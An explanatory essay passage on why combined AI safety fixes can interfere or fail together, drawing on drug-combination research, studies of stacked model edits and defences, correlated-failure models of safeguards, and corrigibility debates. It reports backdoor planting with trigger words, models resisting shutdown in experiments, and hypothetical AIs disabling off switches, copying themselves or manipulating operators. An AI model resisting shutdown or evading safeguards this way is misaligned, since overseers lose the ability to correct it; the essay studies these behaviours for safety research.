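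Katzir and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with ten antibiotics. They measured all 45 pairs at 13 dose combinations each, then used the results to predict the effects of 115 mixtures of three to ten drugs. Their predictions explained 88–96% of the variation in growth, compared with 50–85% for Bliss independence. The errors were about as large as the differences between repeated experiments. The method also worked on nine mixtures of up to five drugs against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

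Both results can hold because whether an interaction counts as emergent depends on the prediction it is compared with. Tekin and colleagues made their predictions by combining growth rates at fixed doses. Katzir and colleagues assumed that each drug changes the effective dose of the others. If drug B makes 8 mg of drug A act like 4 mg, their model uses the effect of A at 4 mg. A third drug may weaken B, which then interferes less with A. This can count as a new three-way interaction under the growth-rate formula, while Katzir and colleagues can predict it from the effects of drug pairs.

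The experiments also used mostly different drugs and different doses, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Katzir and colleagues repeated each measurement only two or three times and may have missed small emergent effects.

Testing pairs can be enough, then, for someone with a good model of how each component changes the others. AI developers have no comparable model for fixes, so although they should still test pairs to help locate the source of a problem, they also need to test the full combination they intend to release. That adds only one more combination, but they have to test it again whenever they change a fix.

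### Why tuberculosis and HIV need several drugs at once

Doctors also combine drugs to keep bacteria and viruses from becoming resistant. A patient with tuberculosis carries a huge number of bacteria, and a few may already have a mutation that protects them from a particular drug. Used alone, that drug kills the others, and the resistant ones multiply.

If N is the number of bacteria and p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions that resist each drug, then the number expected to resist all of them is

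N × p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₖ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a billion bacteria and one in 10 million resists any given drug. About 100 will resist the first drug. Only one in 100 trillion will resist two particular drugs, so only about one in 100,000 such patients would have even a single bacterium that resists both.

The two drugs will almost certainly work, but only if the doctor gives them together. If the doctor gives only the first drug, the 100 bacteria that resist it can grow back to a billion, all of them resistant. About 100 of those will also resist the second drug. When the doctor switches drugs, those 100 survive and multiply, leaving the patient with an infection that neither drug can treat.

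Katzir and colleagues describe a current tuberculosis treatment that uses four drugs for two months, then two drugs for at least four more months. The formula suggests that two can be enough later because N is much smaller by then. Tekin and colleagues note that HIV treatment also uses several drugs. The same reasoning applies because the virus often makes errors when it copies itself, which produces many variants within one patient.

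Multiplying the fractions is valid only if resistance to one drug doesn't make resistance to another more likely. Suppose one bacterium in a billion has a mutation that defeats both drugs, perhaps by pumping them out of the cell. The patient would then have one such bacterium on average, and the chance of having at least one would be about 63% rather than 0.001%. Using drugs with different targets makes such a mutation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The calculation also assumes that both drugs reach every bacterium. If a patient stops taking one drug, or it can't reach part of the lungs, the bacteria not exposed to it need to resist only the other to survive.

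Tekin and colleagues cite studies in which antagonistic drug pairs slowed the development of resistance, so such a pair may stay effective longer than the pair that kills bacteria fastest.

This is the closest medical parallel to an agent that finds the nearest unblocked strategy. Patching one exploit at a time resembles giving one drug after another. If several fixes are in place at once, a single manoeuvre has to get past all of them. If an agent can think of 1,000 manoeuvres and two independent fixes each miss 1% of them, about 10 will get past either fix alone, but on average only 0.1 will get past both.

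The protection weakens as the agent considers more options. Out of a million manoeuvres, about 100 would get past both fixes, and the agent needs only one. A capable agent that understands its fixes can also look for a weakness they share, whereas bacteria mutate without regard to which drugs the patient is taking. Multiplying the fixes' separate failure rates therefore probably overstates how safe they are together.

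## When interventions on one model interfere or fail together

Two fixes can give less protection together than their separate failure rates suggest. Adding the second fix may weaken the first, which developers can discover by measuring the first again. The two fixes may also fail on the same cases even if both still work as well as before, and developers can't detect this overlap from each fix's separate failure rate.

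### One intervention can undo another

Developers often change a model several times after its main training. They may use knowledge editing to correct its answers to particular questions, unlearning to remove knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks, and then compression, which deletes some of the model's parameters or stores them less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of these three kinds of change, using the small open model Llama-3 8B for its main results.

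Each kind of intervention has its own score. For editing, a score of 1 means that the model gives the new answer every time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure composability by applying interventions A and B in both orders and comparing the scores:

order-free error = 1 − max(score with A first, score with B first)

order sensitivity = |score with A first − score with B first|

When they combined one editing method with an unlearning method called gradient difference, the order-free error for the edits was 0.01 and the order sensitivity was 0.67. The edits therefore scored 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. (The paper's printed formula has a minimum where its text describes a maximum, but only the maximum fits these results, because with a minimum the better order would have to score 1.66.) Applying the two methods in the wrong order ruins most of the edits, but a developer who saw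 only the order-free error would think the methods were almost perfectly compatible.

The best order depended on the methods. Edits usually survived better when the researchers deleted parameters before editing, while unlearning usually worked better before compression. Editing worked better before one method that stores parameters less precisely, but after another. Order hardly mattered for some combinations. For example, with an unlearning method called RMU, edits scored at least 0.96 in both orders with every editing method.

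General ability tests missed much of the damage. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Across 12 pairings of an editing method with a compression method, the MMLU score in the better order was always between 58% and 60%, while the score for the edits ranged from 0.58 to 1.00. This is unsurprising, since the researchers edited only 50 facts at a time and the exam mostly covers other things. MMLU did detect some larger failures. In the gradient difference example, the MMLU score differed by 18 percentage points between the two orders.

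Ordinary training can also undo edits. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen, 2025) found that models forget edited facts more easily than facts from their initial training, and that freezing the layers associated with an edit helps to preserve it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also reports that edits often decay, especially in smaller models, and that models sometimes end up giving neither the old answer nor the edited one. But it found that fine-tuning removed edits more effectively when it updated only the unedited layers, which is hard to reconcile with Wen's finding. Until researchers resolve this, developers should retest their edits after any further training.

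### Conflicts between safety, privacy and fairness

Similar problems affect defences against harmful behaviour. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied 32 models, each with a defence against one risk, and measured how the defence affected other risks. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence significantly changed a risk it did not target, usually for the worse. Some of these changes appeared only when the researchers attacked the model to extract private data, not when they questioned it directly. In four cases, they gave the model a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning and the risk did not rise in the same way, which suggests that the defences themselves were responsible.

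Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, then applied two defences in sequence. They used two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness on six small open models, which gave 144 ordered pairs aimed at different risks. To measure how much of the first defence survived, they calculated

relative regression = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (original risk − risk after the first).

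A value of 0 means the first defence kept its full effect, and 1 means the second defence undid it completely. A negative value means the second defence reduced the first risk further.

Safety training cut one model's rate of harmful answers from about 65% to 46.7%. A privacy defence then raised it to about 51%, undoing 23% of the improvement. But the same privacy defence lowered the rate from 29.5% to 25.9% when it followed a different kind of safety training. So knowing that one defence protects privacy and the other safety is not enough to predict whether they will conflict.

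In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first. In 31 of those, it undid at least a tenth of the first defence's benefit. The most consistent conflict came from adversarial safety training, which trains a model to behave safely even when its input has been altered to cause harm. When it followed either of the two fairness defences, it undid 19% to 72% of the reduction in bias on all six models.

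Privacy defences were much more durable. Later defences weakened them in only 9 of 48 pairs, and by more than a tenth in only one. This is a reason to apply privacy defences first, at least on models like these. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. As in Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores mostly stayed close to their original level.

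Both studies propose ways to preserve the first defence or keep the untargeted risk from rising. One method freezes parameters connected to neurons that affect the two risks in opposite ways. In five selected cases, this offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the untargeted risk. The other method penalises training that reverses internal changes the first defence relies on, and reduced the damage in six selected cases. Neither method has been tested broadly. Interference is not inevitable, since the effects of Kutasov and colleagues' methods for reducing misaligned behaviour in Claude added together.

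### Predicting conflicts in advance

Order makes exhaustive testing even less practical, since developers can apply five interventions in 120 different orders. They would benefit from a way to predict which interventions will conflict.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain many of the side effects of defences. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a training example when its answer on that example depends on having trained on it. They list factors related to both, such as the size of the model and how differently it treats examples it has trained on. A defence should make a risk worse if both increase with the same factor, and reduce the risk if one increases while the other decreases.

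Fairness training makes a model's outputs more similar across social groups. Attackers who try to reconstruct training data benefit when those outputs differ, so fairness training should make their attack harder. Duddu and colleagues report that experiments supported this prediction and one other.

The method becomes less clear when factors disagree. Duddu and colleagues list six factors that link adversarial training to attacks that discover whether a particular record was in the training data. Four of them suggest that adversarial training should make these attacks harder, but it makes them easier. They leave it to experts to decide which factor matters most, so their framework is more useful for explaining a known side effect, or for choosing what to test, than for forecasting without expert help. It also predicts how a defence affects other risks, not whether two defences can work together.

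Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, address that second question with a procedure called Def\Con. Suppose a developer applies defence A and then defence B:

1. Do both act at the same stage, whether before, during or after training? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does B change the whole model or dataset? If so, expect a conflict, because B will probably overwrite A. Otherwise, expect none.
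3. Does A rely on a weakness in the model? If not, expect no conflict. If so, go to step 4.
4. Does B remove that weakness? If so, expect a conflict. Otherwise, expect none.

Watermarks show why the last two steps matter. The owner of an image classifier can add a white patch to some training images and give them a chosen label. The model learns to give that label whenever it sees the patch, and a stolen copy will do the same, which helps the owner prove the theft. But attackers plant backdoors the same way, so a later defence against backdoors removes the watermark. In one of Duddu and colleagues' tests, the model's response to the watermark fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as in a model that never had one.

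Duddu and colleagues report that Def\Con correctly classified seven of eight pairs of defences that earlier researchers had tested, and 27 of 30 new pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90% for the earlier pairs and 81% for the new ones. It recognised all 22 compatible new pairs but only five of the eight conflicting ones. Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the missed conflicts, which raised the balanced accuracy on the new pairs to 86%.

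Missed conflicts are more serious than false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test or a lost opportunity. In one missed conflict, the researchers trained a model to resist misleading images and then deleted some of its parameters to remove backdoors. Its accuracy on misleading photographs of faces was 37% with the first defence alone and zero with both. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two defences affected the same parameters, but none of Def\Con's steps checks for this.

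Step 2 may also be too strict for language models. Most of the defences in *Defenses at Odds* retrain the model, so Def\Con would predict that most of them conflict, but the second defence weakened the first in only 57 of 144 pairs. Duddu and colleagues tested small image classifiers and left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Those pairs most closely resemble two rounds of safety training on a language model.

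Def\Con handles three or more defences by reducing the problem to pairs. It checks for conflicts between stages, and within each stage it searches for an order in which no defence conflicts with the next. Duddu and colleagues tried five sets of three defences that they expected to be compatible and found that such sets could work. They did not look for sets that fail even though every pair works. Tekin and colleagues' antibiotic experiments are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

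### Why the strength of the test matters

Even a direct test can mislead if it uses only one level of attack. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing combinations of defences and risks in a standard way. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a language model by adding a trigger word to some of its 67,349 training examples. They then tried private training, which is meant to protect personal data by limiting how much any single example can affect the model. It can also weaken backdoors.

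| Examples with the trigger | Backdoor works after ordinary training | Backdoor works after private training |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

A developer who tested only the first row would think that private training solved the problem, while one who tested only the last would think it was useless against backdoors. Private training limits how much each example can influence the model, which offers little protection when thousands of examples all push the model in the same direction. A measured interaction is therefore specific to the strength of the attack, as well as to the model and the pair of methods. This form of private training also reduced the model's accuracy on normal text by about six to eight percentage points.

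### When working safeguards share a weakness

Suppose a model's training fails to prevent a harmful action in 10% of risky situations, and a separate monitor fails to catch it in 10%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of situations. But if they always fail in the same situations, both fail in 10% of them, and the monitor adds no protection even though neither safeguard interferes with the other.

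Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between, because some situations are harder than others. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a formula for this, which they developed for computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ be the chance that a safeguard fails in a particular situation. If two safeguards find the same situations difficult but otherwise fail independently, then

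chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In any one situation, both fail with probability θ². The average of θ² across all situations equals the variance of θ plus the square of its average, so the independent estimate is correct only if every situation is equally difficult.

For example, suppose 80% of situations are easy and each safeguard fails in 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each safeguard fails in 30% of those. The average failure rate is still 10%, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. The variance is

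0.8 × (0.05 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.01.

The chance that both fail is therefore 0.01 + 0.01 = 2%, twice the independent estimate. The error grows as developers add more safeguards of the same kind:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 850,000 |

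These figures apply when situations arise at random. An agent or attacker who can choose among situations will prefer the hard ones, where two safeguards both fail 9% of the time.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

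Safeguards that work in different ways may have high failure rates in different situations. Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to this case in 1989 by replacing the variance with the covariance, which measures how far the two safeguards' failure rates rise and fall together. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of situation. One safeguard fails in 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and the other has the opposite pattern. Each fails 10% of the time on average, but both fail in only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of situations. This is lower than the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall, so safeguards with opposite weaknesses are worth looking for.

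### Which alignment techniques may fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for weaknesses shared by seven ways of making AI safe. Three train a model on feedback from humans, another AI, or a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two AIs argue and a human picks the winner. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity. Iterated amplification builds a stronger AI by having a human divide hard tasks among weaker ones. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

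Dung and Mai consider seven conditions under which these techniques might fail:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, amplification; debate is unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or increase suddenly | All three kinds of feedback, debate; Scientist AI is unclear |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | All three kinds of feedback, representation engineering |
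| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weaker supervisors, debate; Scientist AI is unclear |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | All three kinds of feedback, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | All three kinds of feedback, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three kinds of feedback share five of the seven conditions. They are also cheap and fit current training methods, so companies may rely on several safeguards with mostly the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary because they share only the last condition. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two if they prove compatible, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

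Several entries in Dung and Mai's table are debatable, to some extent by their own account. They mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also treat extreme ability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect new evidence to change it.

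A more basic objection is that two techniques vulnerable under the same condition may not fail together. Both could be vulnerable to deceptive models, for example, and still catch different ones. A technique gets a mark if it has a "non-negligible chance" of failing under the condition, which could mean 5% or 95%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the table suggests which situations are hard, but not how common they are or how often each technique fails in them.

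The choice of rows and columns also affects the result. Three of the seven techniques are forms of training on feedback, so a large overlap is unsurprising. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a misaligned model can do, although they consider these promising additions. Cost also differs in kind from the other problems, because it can stop developers from using a technique but doesn't make the techniques they do use fail together.

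Their practical advice holds up better than the individual entries. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different ways from existing ones, even if the new techniques are less reliable on their own. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second with the same failure rate and the same hard cases leaves a 2% chance that both fail, as in the earlier example. Adding one that fails 15% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 1.5% chance.

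Developers can measure the overlap between two existing safeguards by running both on the same cases and counting how often both fail. If each fails 10% of the time, 1,000 cases should produce about 10 joint failures if the safeguards are independent and about 20 if they share the hard cases described above. Measuring overlap becomes much harder as safeguards improve. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, independent safeguards would fail together about once in a million, so developers who saw no joint failures in a few thousand cases would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguards share a weakness.

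## Corrigibility as one principle or a list of requirements

Corrigibility is a good test case for these problems because researchers usually define it by a list, such as the five requirements from Soares and colleagues. If each item needs its own fix, the fixes can conflict, overlap or leave gaps. Aran Nayebi accepts that risk and proposes a design with five separate parts. Others hope a single disposition would produce everything on the list. Some settle for a narrower condition that covers only shutdown.

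### The hard problem of corrigibility

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what that single disposition might be. The entry is unsigned, but the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Max Harms attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors. Developers know that they may have built their AI wrongly and may need to correct it, and that it could do damage by taking drastic action without asking. The hard problem is to build an AI that thinks of itself the same way.

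Suppose an AI calculates that a strange plan would score a million points when ordinary plans score 10. An ordinary maximiser would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky's AI would suspect a mistake in its calculation, or in the goal itself, and show the plan to its programmers. It would also accept that it might mispredict how they would correct it, so it wouldn't act on its prediction without consulting them.

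An AI with this attitude has a reason to accept shutdown, be open about its plans, avoid large irreversible actions and build successors that people can correct. The principle may be much simpler than human values, and Yudkowsky suggests that aliens who wanted a correctable AI might need the same principle. An AI might learn it by imagining that it is an error-prone builder of another AI and asking how it would want that AI to behave.

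Even so, Arbital advises against relying on the central principle alone. Unless developers can state the principle formally and check it, they can't know whether an AI that seemed corrigible when it was weak will remain corrigible when a more intelligent version reconsiders the principle. Arbital therefore recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button and cautious planning, and using the principle as a second line of defence.

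### Why uncertainty about the goal falls short

The robot modeled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defers to a human because it isn't sure of its plan. Yudkowsky argues that this deference lasts only while the robot has something left to learn. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that believes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer lunges for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong. To put numbers on the example, suppose the right product is worth 10 points to the AI and the wrong one nothing. The AI expects that if it shuts down, people will achieve something worth 6 points.

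| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 5 |
| Make half red paperclips and half yellow staples | 5 |
| Accept shutdown | 6 |
| Resist, spend 1 point learning which product is right, then make it | 9 |

The last option makes the AI resist a shutdown it would otherwise accept, and once the AI has its answer, it has no further reason to defer. People want neither paperclips nor staples, but the AI never considered that possibility.

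The AI defers to people only because it thinks their actions depend on the right goal, which would let it learn the goal by watching them. If a designer made the AI believe that it couldn't learn any more, it would have to believe that people's actions don't depend on the goal, and it would then have no reason to let them decide.

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed the approach, objects that the example gives the true goal a probability of zero from the start. He argues that an AI that considers every goal people might have would keep asking and adjusting. If its final goal were wrong by only 0.1%, people would probably still be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky replies that the AI will stop asking once more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can currently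 write would have led it to goals far from human values by then. He adds that even a perfect rule would only remove the need to shut the AI down, and wouldn't make the AI allow it.

Their disagreement depends on whether an AI could form a mistaken belief about what people want that no evidence would correct. Russell's answer is reasonable if the AI's starting assumptions are broad enough, but developers want an off switch partly because they can't be sure of that. An AI's uncertainty about goals is therefore useful while it is learning, but is a poor basis for shutdown on its own.

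### Whether a roughly corrigible AI would correct itself

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as Soares and colleagues' paper, is more optimistic. Christiano argues that developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right, because an AI that is close enough will help them improve it.

He starts with an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer wants to stay informed and be able to correct the AI, so serving those preferences includes accepting correction. The AI turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to, so nobody has to balance its rewards. Harms doubts that this would be reliable. Suppose the AI has learned to give happiness too much weight. Revealing the error would please its overseer now, but by the AI's mistaken standard it would make people less happy later. It isn't clear whether the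 AI would reveal it.

Christiano next argues that the relevant preferences are easy to learn, since an AI can predict that people don't want it to lie to them even if it knows little else about human values. Yudkowsky suspects that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano answers that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so an AI that can invent one should also be able to recognise one. This is plausible, but an AI that can recognise deception must still be trained to avoid it.

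The next step is self-correction. An AI with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would like the picture to improve. When it builds a successor, it will try to pass on the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own distorted copy. Christiano contrasts this with an AI that has its own long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so happens to serve them. Such an AI could become an adversary if its values differed slightly from the overseer's.

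Finally, he assumes that likely errors will be small enough for this process to work. He calls the range of recoverable designs a "broad basin of attraction", like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from many starting points. He admits that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin.

The amount of correction matters as well as its direction. Suppose a model has 20 flaws. Before each upgrade, the developers and the model find and fix half of them, and the upgrade adds two new ones. The number of flaws falls to 12, then 8, then 6, and settles near 4. If they find and fix only a tenth each time, the number stays at 20. A model that sincerely wants to improve may still make no progress if nobody can find its flaws.

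*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes this its main objection. It compares an AI developer to someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and drag, but has to work out from theory how the ship will behave in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI faces the equivalent of that storm after it has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. It may then discover a desire it had no occasion to notice before.

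An honest AI can report the flaws it sees, but it too is guessing about how it will change. Developers can make matters worse by training against each visible failure, because this may hide the failure without removing its cause, as seems to have happened with some blackmail tests. According to the essay, every repaired flaw does improve the odds a little, but this route is still "near guaranteed to fail". The second claim is much less secure than the first, because it comes from imagining hidden flaws in systems nobody has built.

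Christiano acknowledges that his argument is "not at all formal" and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of the learning itself. He gave about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and use to analyse AI systems.

### Corrigibility as a singular target

In *0. CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), Harms (2024) proposes that developers aim for corrigibility directly and give an AI no other basic goal. Harms once thought of corrigibility as a loose collection of useful properties, but now thinks that obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown all follow from one simple idea. The idea is that a corrigible AI treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to help its principal, the person or group in charge, find and fix its flaws.

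The AI would still do ordinary work, but only because the principal asked for it. If the principal withdrew the request, the AI would have no reason of its own to continue.

The switch example shows why Harms wants only one goal. Suppose a designer keeps the 10 points for the task and adds 5 for leaving the operator in control. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 7 + 5 = 12, and disabling it is worth 9. But if a more important task is worth 30 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 21 + 5 = 26 and disabling it is worth 29. Disabling the switch becomes the better option once the task is worth more than 20 points, and raising the bonus from 5 to 50 only moves that threshold to 170. An AI that values the task only as something its principal wants has no separate task reward to weigh against the operator's control.

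Harms makes the same objection to adding ethics as a second goal. The AI will probably understand ethics imperfectly, and it may resist correction to protect that understanding. Del Pinal and colleagues' virtuous model resisted giving up power more strongly than the control model, which is limited evidence for this concern.

Harms expects a model trained on varied examples of corrigible behaviour to memorise particular responses first and then develop a loose collection of aims. These would merge into a single motive only with luck. A model might shut down on request, explain its plans and avoid large changes, yet have no reason to do anything similar in situations its training didn't cover. This worry applies to his own proposal as well as to lists of requirements. He hopes developers could find such gaps by slowly exposing the model to new situations in a controlled setting and correcting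 it each time.

Harms and Arbital disagree less than they seem to, even though Arbital recommends particular principles alongside the central one. A separate goal, such as making people happy, could give an AI a reason to resist correction. Developers can avoid this by adding safeguards that only limit what the AI can do in pursuit of its existing goal, such as a reliable suspend button.

MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Harms work, makes a more basic objection, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces. It calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, and a programmer's restrictions are obstacles too. Training that makes an AI more capable may therefore make it less corrigible. MIRI also describes how its own attempts to balance two goals failed. If a designer makes shutdown worth the same 10 points as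 the task, the balance holds until a setback cuts the task's value to 6. With a 30% chance of shutdown, the AI then expects 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 points if it leaves the switch alone, but 9 if it gives up 1 point to provoke shutdown.

Harms takes this objection seriously and doesn't know whether the pull towards corrigibility or the pressure away from it would be stronger. He has also become less confident in the comparison with a valley. Two AIs may behave almost equally well but have very different internal structures, so small adjustments to one may never turn it into the other.

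Harms's attempt to write corrigibility as a formula failed badly. The formula covered imagined cases in which a person acts on values they don't really hold, and it rewarded the AI when the outcomes suited those values. It then subtracted a term for the normal case, in which people act on their real values. Harms meant that term to represent a person having no power, but it let the AI raise its score by making the world terrible in the normal case. The error illustrates the danger of a general fix, where one mistake can affect everything the AI does, but it doesn't refute the informal idea.

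There is also little evidence about how CAST would work in practice. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Wilbin that essentially nobody had tested it. Even if CAST works, people could misuse the AI. A purely corrigible AI might question an order to build a biological weapon and check that its principal understood the consequences, but it would eventually obey. Harms therefore wants such an AI to answer only to wise representatives, a political condition that no training method can ensure.

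### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a condition that is easier to state and train. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until the AI shuts down. Under POST, short for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", an AI can prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long. It may prefer earning 10 points in an hour to earning 9 in an hour, but it has no preference between an hour-long run that goes well and a one-minute run that goes badly.

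Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. If an agent were indifferent between a long run worth 10 points and a short one worth nothing, adding a point to the long run would make the agent prefer it. An agent with no preference between the two may still have none after a small bonus is added. Designers therefore don't have to find a reward for shutdown that exactly balances the reward for the task.

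An agent also needs a rule for choices with uncertain results. Thornley's rule excludes an option if another does at least as well at every possible shutdown time and better at one or more. In the switch example, suppose that each way of preventing shutdown has a tiny chance of failing, so that both lengths remain possible:

| Option | Score if the run is short | Score if the run is full |
|---|---|---|
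| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the switch | −1 | 9 |
| Persuade the operator | −1 | 9 |
| Distract the operator | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Provoke shutdown | −1 | 9 |

Leaving the switch alone is best in both columns. Disabling it previously scored higher only because it made full runs more likely, which the agent no longer counts as a gain. The same rule removes the reason to provoke shutdown, so one rule covers both the second and third of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

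As with path-specific objectives, the protection depends on whether shutdown includes every copy. If the run ends when the original machine stops, building a copy to finish the task scores 8 in both columns. That is better than leaving the switch alone in a short run but worse in a full one, so the rule excludes neither option. Thornley and Sami Petersen propose that the agent should then maximise its expected score, which is 8 for building the copy and 7 for leaving the switch alone. If the run continues until every copy stops, building one scores −2 or 8, and the rule excludes it.

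POST also leaves other motives in place. An agent that gains half a point by rerouting the switch's power cable would still reroute it. Harms adds that an AI might manipulate people to obtain resources, without caring whether they could turn it off. Thornley replies that such an AI wouldn't give up anything to hide the manipulation from people who might shut it down, so those people would have a good chance of noticing. Harms doubts this, because subtle manipulation may work better. Thornley accepts that truly corrigible agents would have advantages, but thinks developers are more likely to succeed in training POST. They could then try to train corrigibility into the preferences that POST allows.

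Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The training reward discouraged them from choosing the same length again and again. The researchers then measured two things:

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins collected ÷ most coins possible at that length)

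With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents learned to score close to the maximum on both measures. This supports the claim that developers can train this pattern of choice. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, because the agents were choosing between game lengths, not deciding whether to obey a person.

Thorstad's main criticism is that usefulness doesn't count the benefits of running for longer. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long game collects 10, while a neutral agent averages 5.5, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues recognise that total coins are closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. How much this matters depends on the job. In the switch example, the designer loses nothing, because leaving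 the switch alone is the desired behaviour. But a delivery robot might refuse a detour to recharge if a flat battery counted as shutdown.

### Whether shutdown is as hard as it seems

Thorstad also questions the problem that POST is supposed to solve. The relevant case for arguments about existential risk is an AI that people have asked to stop and whose actions would lead to catastrophe. He argues that existing work doesn't show that such an AI would be hard to shut down.

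Among other things, Thorstad criticizes a theorem by Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that respects people's wishes may also care about obeying for its own sake. Caring about obedience in this way violates Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

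Thorstad finds the experimental evidence weak too. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models solved maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced their rates to 2%, 0% and 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others reduced its rate to 2%. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models that they should shut down by asking for the next problem, the behaviour disappeared. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

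In an earlier exchange with Harms, Thornley agreed that training might well give an AI an aversion to interfering with its shutdown button that was strong enough to keep it under control early on. But he didn't think such training could make developers more than 95% confident that they could shut it down, because the AI might learn the wrong lesson or only pretend to have learned the right one.

Thorstad is right that a theorem about an agent nobody has asked to stop can't show what it would do if asked. But his alternative also has a gap, because an AI that treats a request as evidence will obey only while it thinks the person may know something it doesn't. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Developers also need to stop AIs that are making ordinary mistakes, often before anyone can show that a catastrophe is likely.

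### Shutdown as the AI's main goal

Designers could make an AI want to shut down, instead of removing its reasons to resist shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple version by Martin and colleagues, in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but makes it useless.

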